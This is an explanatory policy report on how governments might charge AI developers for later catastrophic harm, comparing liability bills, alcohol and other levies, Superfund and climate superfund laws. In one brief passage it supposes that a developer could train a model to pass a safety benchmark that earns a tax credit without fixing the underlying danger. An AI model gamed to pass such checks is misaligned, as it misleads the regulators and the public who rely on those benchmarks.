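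At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". But a recklessness standard would not hold a developer liable for damage done by a system it had built and tested with ordinary care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to adopt strict liability instead. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals. Most of the Republicans present were more worried about falling behind China. President Trump had met AI executives the day before, and they had signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

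Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because the victims of a catastrophe may never have used the product.

A separate group of senators has been negotiating a duty of care. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that the duty would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The commerce secretary could request proof that developers had taken reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic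 Risks* (2026).

A duty of care, unlike damages, can apply before anybody gets hurt. But the draft Senate bill could conflict with Weil's proposal. Most American tort law is state law, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. Weil has warned that courts sometimes read federal rules as replacing the right to sue, and he wants any new regulation to state explicitly that it doesn't replace that right.

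Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing for when they take control in January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). Trump could veto the bills.

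### Which tools could reach Company A

A could be strictly liable if its weights were running inside B's system. Weil considers a case where one company trains a large model, a second adapts it and a third deploys it. He thinks victims could sue all three, and each would be strictly liable if its own step was abnormally dangerous. In many American states, victims could collect the full amount from any company held liable, which could then seek contributions from the others. So A might have to pay the full amount if B were bankrupt. But even Weil thinks a lawsuit against A would fail if B had only read A's published methods, or had hurried because A was winning B's customers.

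In the original example, A would owe no near-miss damages, because its model harmed nobody and no one would have a reason to sue. If A's model did cause a near miss, N would include the catastrophes that this model might have caused. A court could in principle add the risk that A's methods posed when other companies used them, but it would struggle to trace those effects. Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve this problem, because an insurer pays only what A is liable for.

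The bills on reckless design and product liability have similar limits. A duty of care might apply to A earlier, if preventing catastrophic risks includes considering what competitors will build with a model. The power to block a release would be more useful against A if the danger came from its weights, since nobody can recall weights after release. Trout's fee could also cover the risk that A adds to later systems, if the experts could estimate that risk.

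Shared residual liability would be the easiest way to hold A liable, because nobody would have to trace B's system back to A's work. A would owe its $750 billion just for being a frontier developer when the disaster happened. But it would owe the same amount even if B had never used A's methods, and nothing if it had helped B but left the industry before the disaster.

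## Alcohol taxes and other charges for later costs

Governments already charge some companies for later harm without tracing any particular harm back to them. A large American brewer pays a federal tax of about 5 cents on every can of beer, whether or not the buyer later causes a car crash. Nobody has to prove that the beer contributed to a crash or that the brewer did anything wrong. Each can adds a small chance of harm to other people, and the tax can serve as a price for that chance.

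Drinkers pay most of the tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Alcohol Excise Taxes* (2024) reports extensive evidence that sellers pass alcohol taxes on through higher prices, and sometimes raise prices by more than the tax. The contributor-pays principle supports charging drinkers, since they cause the crashes. According to Boston University School of Public Health's *Alcohol Taxes Only Cover Part of Excessive Drinking Costs* (2019), public health researcher Jason Blanchette thinks it fair for both the heaviest drinkers and the companies that make and sell alcohol to cover its costs to society.

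Company A could pay in the same way for the risk it adds. Alcohol taxes also count against the view that only the later actor should pay. The brewer pays the tax even though a drunk driver's decision to drive is about as free as the decision by B's managers to skip their tests.

Congress introduced alcohol taxes to raise revenue, not to charge for the harm that drinking does to others. It first taxed whiskey in 1791 to fund the new government and repay debts from the Revolution, and later increases mostly paid for wars or reduced deficits. Harm to others became the usual justification only after income taxes had replaced alcohol taxes as a main source of revenue. The long history of alcohol taxes is therefore weak evidence that the public accepts the principle of charging for such harm.

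### Three jobs for one charge

A charge on a risky product can discourage people from making or using it, pay for the damage it causes, or fund the officials who oversee the industry. Faivre and Cen divide the purposes of AI taxes similarly, but their second is redistribution, which includes sharing AI's gains as well as covering its costs.

The right size for a tax depends on its purpose. A tax meant to discourage harmful use should equal, on each additional unit, the harm that unit is likely to do to others. A tax meant to pay for damage has to raise as much as the damage costs, and the law has to reserve the revenue for that purpose. A tax meant to fund oversight only has to cover the cost of inspectors, which may be far less than the harm they are trying to prevent.

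A charge that does one job well can do another badly. Suppose ten developers each plan a release like A's, with an expected external cost of $10 million that $1 million of precautions would reduce to $2 million. A corrective tax would persuade all ten to take the precautions, and the government would collect $20 million. If inspecting the developers costs $50 million, the tax has reduced the expected harm but raised $30 million too little to pay for the inspections. Faivre and Cen note that companies may instead treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before, in which case it raises plenty of money without preventing any harm.

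Existing taxes and fees serve a mix of purposes. Marquette University's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025), a lecture on tax law, uses alcohol as a classic example of discouraging an activity with a tax instead of direct rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Excise Taxes* distinguishes such "sin" taxes from regulatory taxes, which can offset the cost of protecting public safety, and from user charges, such as those drivers pay for highways. American tobacco companies also pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of their products.

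### How much of the cost alcohol taxes cover

*The Composition and Magnitude of Alcohol Taxes in States* (Blanchette, Chaloupka and Naimi, 2019) compared American alcohol taxes with the cost of excessive drinking in 2010. The researchers converted every tax into an amount per standard drink, such as a 12-ounce can of beer or a 5-ounce glass of wine. Taxes of a fixed sum per gallon or barrel were simple to convert. For taxes set as a percentage of the price, they used average national prices and assumed that people buy three-quarters of their alcohol in shops and the rest in bars and restaurants. They then weighted beer, wine and spirits by how much of each people bought in each state.

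The main results cover Washington, D.C., and the 32 states where private companies handle all alcohol sales. The other states sell some of the alcohol themselves, which makes their taxes hard to compare. The median state tax was 13 cents a drink, and federal taxes brought the total to 21 cents. Excessive drinking cost about $2.05 a drink, of which government bore about 80 cents. Taxes therefore covered about 10% of the total cost and 27% of the government's part. Even the highest shares were only 15% of the total cost, in Tennessee, and 41% of the government's part, in North Dakota.

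The 21 cents includes general sales taxes, which people also pay on most other goods. *Alcohol Taxation and Regulation in the European Union* (Cnossen, 2006) leaves out value-added tax, the European equivalent, because it doesn't make alcohol more expensive relative to other goods. Leaving out American sales taxes would make the shortfall larger.

The $2.05 is easier to dispute. It covers lost productivity, medical care, courts, and policing, but not pain and suffering, so in one way it is too low. But some of the lost productivity is the drinkers' own loss, which many economists would leave out. Cnossen starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the government should restrain people only to prevent harm to others. On this view, the death of a passerby hit by a drunk driver is a reason for a tax, but the driver's own death, though a tragedy, is not.

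The Congressional Research Service uses an estimate that counts only costs to others. In 2024 prices, it is $1.34 per ounce of pure alcohol, compared with about 25 cents in federal, state and local taxes. A standard drink contains 0.6 ounces, so the external cost is about 80 cents a drink and the tax about 15 cents. Violence and drunk driving account for almost 90% of the cost. The estimate subtracts the later medical costs that society avoids when drinkers die early. It matches Blanchette and colleagues' 80 cents only by coincidence, because their figure is what governments spent in 2010, while this one includes losses to crash victims and other private individuals.

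Both estimates use old data, one from 2010 and the other from 2007. *Alcohol Facts*, from Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, still uses the 2010 national total of $249 billion. Tax receipts are easier to update. Vital City's *The Failures of Alcohol Regulation* compares the roughly $14.10 per person that New York State collected in alcohol excise taxes in 2022 with a public cost of $358 per person in 2010. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it ignores federal and sales taxes. Taxes fall short of alcohol's costs in other countries too. Vital Strategies' *Alcohol Is Too Cheap, and It’s Costing Lives and Tax Revenue* (2026), which presents a new international scorecard from Johns Hopkins University, puts the cost of alcohol at over 2% of national income in much of the world.

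Inflation explains part of the shortfall. Many alcohol taxes are fixed sums per gallon, and Congress last raised the main federal rates in 1991. State taxes of this type lost about 30% of their value between 1991 and 2015. AI developers often bill for a model's use by the token, a unit of text. A fixed charge per token could become outdated even faster than the alcohol taxes if models became more dangerous each year.

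Producers' political influence may explain more about how countries tax alcohol. In 2006, Italy and Spain had no excise tax on ordinary wine and France charged 3 cents a bottle, while Britain and Ireland charged about €2. France, Italy and Spain made half the world's wine. A country with a large AI industry might be just as reluctant to tax it.

Governments sometimes charge more than the external cost. The Congressional Research Service cites an external cost for cigarettes of 44 cents a pack at current prices, while federal, state and local taxes come to about $2.79. The external cost is low mostly because smokers who die early collect less in pensions and other benefits.

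### Whether the money reaches the harm

Some governments reserve part of their alcohol revenue for dealing with the harm drinking causes. *State Alcohol Taxes Creep Up* describes a 2009 count of 20 states with laws linking alcohol taxes to alcohol-related harm. Twelve states put some of the money into treatment and rehabilitation, and 12 funded education or prevention. Alaska set aside half of its alcohol excise revenue for treatment and prevention, and Idaho set aside 20% of its beer tax for treatment.

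A New Hampshire law of 2000 reserves 5% of the gross profits from the state's alcohol sales for prevention, treatment and recovery, but legislators have often diverted or withheld the money, according to New Futures' *2025 Alcohol Fund Fact Sheet* (2025). HPF Hub's *How is the fund used?* lists Switzerland and Bulgaria as also spending alcohol taxes on alcohol control, while Azerbaijan sends a fixed amount per liter of spirits to its health insurance agency.

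Legislators would be even more tempted to divert a levy for later AI harm. People with alcohol problems need treatment every year, and their doctors and families can complain when the money is diverted. The people a later AI system will harm don't yet know it, so they can't complain. Legislators could spend the fund on something popular and leave office before anyone needed it.

### Moderate drinkers and careful developers

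A tax on every drink also charges people who never hurt anyone. If the tax equaled the average external cost of 80 cents a drink, someone who had one beer a day would pay $292 a year, probably for very little harm. Someone who had ten a day would pay ten times as much, $2,920, but may well do a hundred times the damage.

An alcohol tax burdens moderate drinkers less than it might seem, because heavy drinkers buy most of the alcohol. About 10% of American adults drink 60% of it, and nearly a third don't drink at all. *The Effects of Prices on Alcohol Use and its Consequences* argues that under current taxes, nondrinkers subsidize drinkers, especially the heaviest ones. Keeping the tax low to protect moderate drinkers therefore shifts costs to nondrinkers, who have even less to do with the harm.

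Taxes are less effective at reducing heavy drinking. The Congressional Research Service cites a review in which a 10% price increase reduced heavy drinking by only 2.8%, compared with about 6% for wine drinking in general. Suppose the tax on a $2 drink rises from 15 cents to 80 cents and is passed on in full to the buyer. If the same relationship held for such a large increase, heavy drinkers would cut back by about 9%. The government would collect nearly five times as much from them, but most of the harm from their drinking would continue. Other studies have found larger effects on binge drinking, so this estimate may be too low.

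More precise rules, such as penalties for drunk driving, could help. Researchers also have workable definitions of excessive drinking. *Who Would Pay for State Alcohol Tax Increases in the United States?* defines it as five or more drinks on one occasion for men or four or more for women, an average of more than two drinks a day for men or more than one for women, or any drinking by adults under 21. But a brewer can't know who will drink a given can, so the tax on it has to be the same for every drinker.

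Careful AI developers have a stronger complaint about a levy on revenue than moderate drinkers have about alcohol taxes. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $1 billion a year. The careful one adds risk with an expected cost of $2 million, and the careless one adds $18 million. A levy of 1% of revenue raises $20 million, which matches the total expected cost, but each company pays $10 million. The careful company therefore pays $8 million too much and the careless one $8 million too little, and neither can lower its bill by running more tests. Heavy drinkers at least pay more tax because they buy more drinks, whereas a careless developer doesn't necessarily sell more than a careful one, and may sell less if customers prefer reliable products.

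The government could charge careful developers a lower rate. Faivre and Cen mention credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, but warn that such credits require more definitions and enforcement and could encourage gaming. Alcohol taxes provide an example of such gaming. American law taxes spirits more heavily than wine and gives producers a credit for wine they mix into spirits. In 1989, the ingredients for a gallon of cordial that was half wine cost 81 cents, three times as much as those for a gallon made without wine. After tax, the wine version was cheaper, at $3.78 instead of $5.52. Officials and industry representatives told government auditors that producers sometimes added wine only for the tax benefit. An AI developer could likewise train a model to pass the benchmark that earned a credit without addressing the danger the benchmark was meant to detect.

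### Three charges for a defined later cost

Legislators rarely designed alcohol taxes to match a particular bill. Three other charges have a closer connection to the cost they cover.

| Charge | Rate | Payer | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Waste Fund, from 1983 | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity sold; zero since 2014 | Nuclear power companies, and their customers through electricity prices | Permanent disposal of spent fuel | $51.4 billion in hand in September 2025, but no permanent disposal site |
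| US vaccine injury excise, from 1988 | 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents | Manufacturers, producers and importers | Compensation for people injured by vaccines, and running the program | Over $5 billion in compensation, and about $4.6 billion in the fund |
| Great Britain's gambling levy, from April 2025 | Mostly 0.1% to 1.1% of the previous year's gambling revenue after winnings | Licensed gambling companies, including software suppliers | 50% treatment, 30% prevention, 20% research | Just under £120 million in the first year |

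The nuclear fee is the closest to a charge for B's disaster, because power companies began paying decades before the cost would arise. Their customers used the electricity, and without the fee, later taxpayers would have had to pay to deal with the waste. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, commercial generators had paid $21.8 billion into the fund by September 2025, and interest and other income had added $37.3 billion. The government had spent $7.5 billion on its first planned disposal site, most of it on work at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

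But the site never opened. Nevada fought the project for years, and the Obama administration abandoned it. The Department of Energy (2025) asked for about $12 million for 2026 to oversee the fund, a job that includes guarding and maintaining Yucca Mountain. The fund gained over $1.9 billion in 2025, nearly all of it interest. Power companies still store the waste, mostly at their own plants, and taxpayers have paid them billions of dollars in damages because the government didn't collect the waste on time.

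The fee stopped because the Department of Energy could not justify it. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the department to propose a fee of zero until it could. The department had estimated that the fund might end up anywhere from trillions of dollars short to trillions of dollars in surplus, and the court found that range too wide to be useful. An agency estimating the cost of harm from later AI systems would have much less information, since engineers at least know how much nuclear waste exists and what it is made of. A developer could then challenge its levy in court on the same grounds.

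The vaccine excise tax has done better at reaching the people it was meant for. The program it funds covers medical expenses, lost wages and legal fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, according to HRSA (2025), the American health agency that runs it. The law reserves the fund for these claims and for limited running costs, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes American laws. *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), a Treasury report, shows that the fund had about $4.6 billion invested.

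In return, vaccine makers get substantial protection from lawsuits. Injured people must apply to the program before they can sue, and manufacturers are generally immune from claims over unavoidable side effects, as PolicyRisk explains. AI developers might welcome a similar bargain, but it would weaken their incentive to be careful. The vaccine tax depends on how many diseases a dose prevents, so a manufacturer can't reduce it by making a safer vaccine. Regulators provide that incentive by checking that vaccines are safe before anyone can sell them. AI developers face no equally strict approval process.

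The vaccine program can also leave out new products, because it covers a vaccine only after Congress has approved a tax on it and the health secretary has added it to the list. A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would raise the tax to $2.20 and extend it to several more vaccines, including those against COVID-19, once the secretary lists them, according to PolicyRisk. If legislators take years to add new vaccines to an existing program, an AI levy that listed specific kinds of system could quickly become outdated.

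Great Britain's gambling levy replaced voluntary payments, under which some companies gave as little as £1 a year, according to the UK government. The government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists rates of 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1% for family entertainment centers. The rates roughly distinguish kinds of gambling, but two online casinos pay the same rate even if one carefully protects addicted customers and the other pursues them. Even the 1.1% rate is probably too low to discourage much gambling.

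The levy is better suited to funding services. In November 2026, England's public health office provisionally allocated £39.7 million to 40 voluntary and community organizations for preventing gambling harm (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). The money pays for help and research, not compensation for individual gamblers' losses. A levy on AI developers could similarly pay for safety research now, which might be more useful to B's victims than compensation afterward.

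### How far the comparison with alcohol holds

Alcohol harm happens every year, so researchers can count crashes and assaults and adjust their estimates. But the estimates for one drink still range from 80 cents to $2.05, depending mainly on whose losses count. The uncertainty about B's disaster is much greater. The rival experts in the earlier near-miss lawsuit would propose taxes that differ by a factor of 10,000. Faivre and Cen reply that a government can deliberately set a tax too low and still collect useful revenue. That helps with the second and third jobs, but a very low tax won't stop a dangerous release.

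Regular losses are also easier to pay for. Each year's alcohol taxes can pay for that year's hospital care, but a single disaster needs a large sum all at once. At $10 million a release, the government would need 10,000 releases like A's to collect the $100 billion the disaster would cost. If the disaster happened after 100 releases, the fund would hold $1 billion, or 1% of the cost. The Nuclear Waste Fund has taken 42 years to reach about $50 billion, mostly through interest. A government could borrow the shortfall and repay it from later levies if the AI industry was still making money.

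The most damaging difference is that a tax on A's sales may not reach B. When a brewer raises its prices, the people who might drive drunk pay more, and some of them drink less. When A raises its prices, A's customers pay more, but B may not be one of them. B could read A's published methods, hire A's engineers or download A's free weights without paying any of the tax. The tax might even help B by making A's products more expensive than B's. It would reach B only if B bought A's model as a research tool or paid the same tax on its own products.

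However, it isn't unusual to charge a supplier for harm done through another company's product. Britain's gambling levy charges companies that supply gambling software the same 1.1% as online operators, even if the suppliers take no bets themselves. But those suppliers have contracts with casinos, which pay to use their software. The comparison therefore fits A's sales to B and any weights that B licenses, but not ideas that B copies or the pressure A puts on B by winning its customers.

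Reducing the taxed activity should also reduce the harm. This is plausible for alcohol, since people who drink less are less likely to crash, but the evidence is mixed. One study found no lasting fall in fatal alcohol-related crashes after Illinois sharply raised its alcohol taxes in 1999 and 2009. A tax on A's sales would probably discourage investors and so slow the development of later systems a little. But A could still publish a dangerous method or release its weights without selling anything. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing an activity close to its source when production causes irreversible harm. Their example is the unrestricted release of frontier models without safeguards. A charge on the release would fit that case better than a tax on sales.

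People can also avoid a tax by going elsewhere. The 2009 Illinois increase did appear to reduce crashes in counties that didn't border another state, perhaps because drinkers in the other counties could buy alcohol across the border. After Prohibition ended, Congress kept taxes low enough for legal distillers to compete with bootleggers, who still sold an estimated 45 million gallons in 1934. The Gambling Commission charges Britain's levy only on revenue from customers who are physically in Great Britain. A similar rule for AI would reach foreign developers with British customers, but not their sales elsewhere. That matters less for gambling, because the harm mostly occurs near the gambler. But B's system could harm people in Britain even if neither A nor B had ever sold anything there.

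The economic theory fits AI better than alcohol in one respect. Much of the harm from drinking falls on people who chose to drink, so economists disagree about how much of it to tax. Most of B's victims would have had no say in what A or B did, so nearly all of their losses would be external.

The comparison works best for oversight. Inspectors' salaries recur every year and are easy to add up, and A's own work creates the need for inspectors, whatever B does later. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, up to $10 million for 2026. At the gambling levy's top rate of 1.1%, a single developer with $1 billion in revenue would pay $11 million.

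## Billing past contributors after the harm

To charge Company A today, a government has to guess how likely B's disaster is and how much damage it would do. It could instead wait to see what happens and then bill everyone who contributed. The United States has done this with toxic waste since 1980, and Vermont and New York have tried to do it with climate change.

### How Superfund bills old polluters

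Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker chemical company buried about 21,000 tons of waste in Love Canal, an unfinished canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board for a dollar, with a warning in the deed about the chemicals. The board built a school there anyway, and developers later built houses nearby. By the late 1970s chemicals were seeping into basements, and hundreds of families had to leave.

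Congress responded in 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, better known as Superfund. The law allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to clean up a contaminated site and bill the companies connected with it. These include the site's present owner, its owners at the time of the dumping, and companies that arranged for someone to dispose of their waste there.

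The liability covers dumping from before 1980. A company owes money even if it broke no law and took every usual precaution. If there is no reasonable way to divide the harm, the government can collect the whole cost from one company, which may then sue the others for their shares. So when some polluters have gone bankrupt, the remaining companies usually pay the bankrupt companies' shares.

Congress set up a trust fund for sites where every polluter is gone. At first, most of the money came from taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals, so those industries paid for some waste that no surviving company had dumped. Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995, and ordinary taxpayers gradually took over the cost. Congress restored the chemical tax in 2021 and the oil tax in 2022.

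At Love Canal, the government still had a company to bill. Occidental Petroleum had bought Hooker, which dumped the waste, in 1968. In 1988 a federal judge held Occidental's chemical subsidiary liable, although the school board had known about the waste. In 1995 Occidental agreed to pay the federal government $129 million, more than forty years after the dumping ended. Superfund can therefore make an early contributor pay even when a later actor made a bad decision. But Hooker's own waste did the damage, so the closest AI parallel is a disaster in which A's weights are running inside B's system.

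The law is much weaker against a company that only supplied a useful product. Shell sold pesticides to a distributor in Arvin, California, and knew that some spilled during deliveries. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that Shell owed nothing, because it had meant to sell the pesticide, not to dispose of it. The distributor had gone out of business and the railroads that owned part of the site owed only 9%, which left the government with most of the bill. A also sells a useful product, knowing that some of its work will end up in dangerous systems. An AI law would have to cover suppliers like A explicitly.

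### The climate versions

Vermont passed the first climate superfund law in May 2024. It makes large fossil fuel companies pay part of the state's costs of adapting to climate change, based on what they produced and refined from 1995 to 2024, according to NOFA-VT's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law*. NOFA-VT, an organic farming association, is helping defend the law in court. Only companies tied to more than a billion metric tons of emissions worldwide have to pay. The law sets no total, so officials must first work out what those emissions have cost Vermont.

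New York's law, signed that December, set the total at $75 billion over 25 years and covered emissions from 2000 to 2024. Each company above the same threshold would pay in proportion to its emissions, whether or not it was at fault, and the state had until June 2028 to send the demands. A memo by the law's sponsors, described in *West Virginia v. James* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York), linked the coal producer now called Alpha Metallurgical Resources to about 4.3 billion tons and put its bill at $68 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 25 years.

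Both states count emissions from all the fuel a company extracted or refined, though its customers burned most of it. They therefore charge the supplier for what users did with a legal product, whereas Shell did not have to pay on that basis under Superfund.

The calculation is manageable because a ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. Nobody has to prove that Alpha's coal caused a particular flood. New York's legislators said it was now possible to determine each company's share "with great accuracy".

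### Why a judge struck down New York's law

On August 31, 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law preempts New York's law, leaving no room for a state law of this kind. She followed a 2021 appeals court decision that stopped New York City from suing five oil companies over the cost of protecting itself from climate change. The appeals court reasoned that emissions cross borders and need a uniform national rule, and that large damages would in effect regulate companies far outside New York.

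The state argued that its law was different because a bill for past emissions can't reduce them, and that the law compensated New Yorkers rather than regulating anybody. Sannes answered that requiring compensation is itself a way of governing conduct, and that the companies didn't have to prove the law would change theirs. That answer is only partly convincing as economics. Alpha can't undo the mining it did in 2005, but it might mine less coal now if it expects another bill.

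Sannes found nothing in the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, that authorized New York's charge on worldwide emissions. The act lets states limit pollution from sources within their borders and allows lawsuits under the law of the state where the pollution began. New York pointed out that in February 2026 the EPA had withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Sannes thought this made no difference, because Congress had left it to the EPA to decide whether to regulate the gases. Charging foreign producers would also intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

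A second federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, ruled against the law on September 23 and barred the state from enforcing it, according to the law blog Gravel2Gavel. New York is appealing both decisions, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026).

A federal judge heard two challenges to Vermont's law in March 2026 but had not decided them by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*. The 2021 decision binds that judge too, though she might decline to extend it from lawsuits to statutes. Legislators in 11 other states had introduced similar bills by September. New Jersey's had stalled, and the rest had failed.

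The Supreme Court could change this in *Suncor v. Boulder*, where it is considering whether federal law rules out a 2018 lawsuit in which Boulder, Colorado, seeks damages from oil companies under state law. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims can proceed. After the October 5 hearing, Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as skeptical of Boulder, while ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described the justices as divided and looking for consensus. The Court may also find that it has no jurisdiction, which would leave the 2021 decision in force in New York and Vermont.

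Much of Sannes's reasoning wouldn't apply to AI. Federal courts have handled disputes over interstate pollution for more than a century, but AI has no similar legal history and no equivalent of the Clean Air Act. However, the draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws could create the same obstacle, and a state that billed a Chinese developer might still be accused of conducting foreign policy. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a billing law itself, as it did with Superfund.

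### Frazier's AI Superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) proposed that states prepare to do the same with AI. His main example is a marked rise in cyberattacks over five years. If investigators could trace a meaningful fraction of the attacks to advances in AI, which he calls "a big assumption", the developers of the models involved would pay part of what the public had spent on recovery. He would also bill large companies that adopted AI so quickly that they caused mass unemployment.

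Frazier considers the objection that only those who misuse a model should pay. He replies that carmakers aren't liable for accidents caused solely by drivers, but are liable for harm caused by defective cars, sometimes even harm to people outside the car. In his view, a developer that can't make a model resistant to seriously harmful misuse shouldn't deploy it.

He also suggests that dividing the bill may be easier than people think, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. When he wrote, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (large models with many uses), and some of their products had more than 100 million monthly users. He still calls a fair and accurate division "a big if".

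Billing past contributors after the harm is most plausible for attacks carried out with the developers' own models. A company that runs its model as a service can search its logs for the attackers' requests. If there were thousands of attacks, investigators could also estimate each model's share of the total without getting every case right.

B's disaster is a single event, and A's model may have played no direct part in it. Officials could use a short list of leading companies to decide whom to bill, but not how much to charge each one. The number of users is a poor guide to the amount, because a small company with no customers could have published the method that B needed most. The list also goes out of date quickly, and Frazier's four companies, for example, don't include Anthropic.

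Including earlier contributors makes the list much longer. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017. If supplying an essential method were enough for liability, Google would owe something for almost every later disaster involving such a model, including ones nobody could have foreseen in 2017. Officials would need a cutoff date, as Vermont and New York did, and some way to compare a published method with a set of weights or a year of competitive pressure. Carbon dioxide can be measured in tons, but these contributions have no common unit. So Frazier's claim holds up fairly well for misuse of today's models but badly for harm by later ones.

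### Charging now or billing later

In theory the two approaches can cost A the same. Suppose B's disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and A's release accounts for a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example. Under a corrective tax, A would pay $10 million now. If billed after the disaster, A would pay a tenth of the $100 billion in damage, or $10 billion. Since A has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving that bill, its expected payment is also $10 million.

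But officials need to know less to calculate the bill than to set the tax, because they don't have to estimate how likely the disaster is. They need only the damage, which they can count, and A's share of it. They could also find out whether B used A's weights, copied a method, or did neither. And if the disaster never happens, no developer pays for it.

Even after the harm has happened, an earlier developer's share of the responsibility can remain unclear. It depends on what the later developer would have built without the earlier one's work, and examining the harm won't reveal that. Investigators may also judge the earlier developer's decisions too harshly because they know the outcome.

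The larger problem is that A, like B, may be judgment-proof. If A is worth $2 billion, it can pay no more than that toward a $10 billion bill, so its expected payment falls from $10 million to $2 million. If there is also a 50% chance that A will have closed and spent its money before the bill arrives, its expected payment falls to $1 million. A's managers may care even less about the bill if they plan to sell their shares first.

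Critics also object that these charges change the rules afterward. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Moore*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes Vermont's charges as retroactive penalties for lawful emissions and argues that they violate the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments, which among other things protect property and forbid excessive fines. Sannes did not need to decide such claims in New York's case. Frazier worries about the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, but since 1798 the Supreme Court has applied that ban only to criminal punishment.

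Courts have repeatedly upheld Superfund's liability for past conduct, but such liability has a limit. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court stopped the government from using a 1992 law to charge a company for retired miners' health care. The company had left coal mining in 1965.

With AI, legislators can avoid most of this complaint because the disaster hasn't happened yet. Congress could announce now that it will bill contributors to a future disaster, and define who counts as a contributor. A would then have fair warning and could take the bill into account before its next release. But A might doubt the threat, because a future Congress could cancel the bill, especially if A had by then become too important to bankrupt.

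Billing contributors later is useless if the harm is so extreme that no courts or survivors remain. Superfund works because people survive to clean up the site, and because poisoned soil can often be made safe. After a disaster that extreme, lawsuits would be useless too, and only a charge collected beforehand could help.

Billing contributors after the harm makes the most sense for harms of up to a few billion dollars that appear within a few years, while most contributors are still in business. For larger or slower harms, the government needs at least some of the money in advance. It could collect part of the expected cost now and deduct that payment from any later bill. American law requires operators of hazardous-waste landfills to show, while the sites are still open, that they can pay to close them safely.

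### Records to keep now

Even a perfectly designed bill would fail without evidence. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) advises energy companies near New York's threshold to preserve their production and emissions records despite the ruling. Coal and oil companies have always had to measure what they sell, but AI developers have less reason to keep the records that would connect A's work to B's system. Each route between A's work and B's system would also leave different evidence.

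| How A's work reached B | Records that could show it |
|---|---|
| Released weights | Copies of every version A released, and B's record of which weights it started from |
| Distillation | A's logs of customers who asked unusually large numbers of questions, and B's list of its sources of training data |
| Published methods | B's dated experiment notes and design documents |
| A's model as a research tool | B's record of which code, experiments and training examples the model produced |
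| Competition | B's internal papers on why it chose its release date |
| Investment | Investors' explanations of why they funded B, though these would rarely single out A |

A would also need to keep its risk estimates, test results and near-miss reports, which would show what it foresaw and how careful it was. Someone should record who buys A's assets if it fails, since Love Canal's victims depended for compensation on a company that had bought the polluter.

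B would hold most of the evidence in the table. If the law charged each company only its share, B would have reason to keep that evidence, because proof that A contributed would reduce B's bill. A would have the opposite incentive, and could delete its logs under an ordinary privacy policy long before anyone asked for them. The law would need to set a minimum period for keeping records, probably ten years or more, and limit who could read customers' conversations. An independent archive could hold copies in case A closed or the disaster destroyed B's files. Officials could also presume a larger share for any company that failed to keep its records.

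## Proposed taxes on AI companies

A tax is the most familiar way for a government to raise money for later AI harms before they happen. American lawmakers proposed several taxes on AI companies in 2026, mostly to help people who lose their jobs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from fees on data centers to taxes on layoffs.

Some supporters of these taxes want to charge AI companies for harm that AI does. Others think companies that gain so much from AI should share the gains, or support the taxes simply because the companies can afford to pay. The reason for a tax affects what officials would have to know before they could charge a company.

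### Charging for lost jobs

Three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* describes a yearly tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Each company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of its tokens and 3% of what it receives for AI services, including some deals with affiliated companies. A company with $1 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $30 million. It would owe more only if its tokens were worth over $1.5 billion, perhaps because it gave many of them away.

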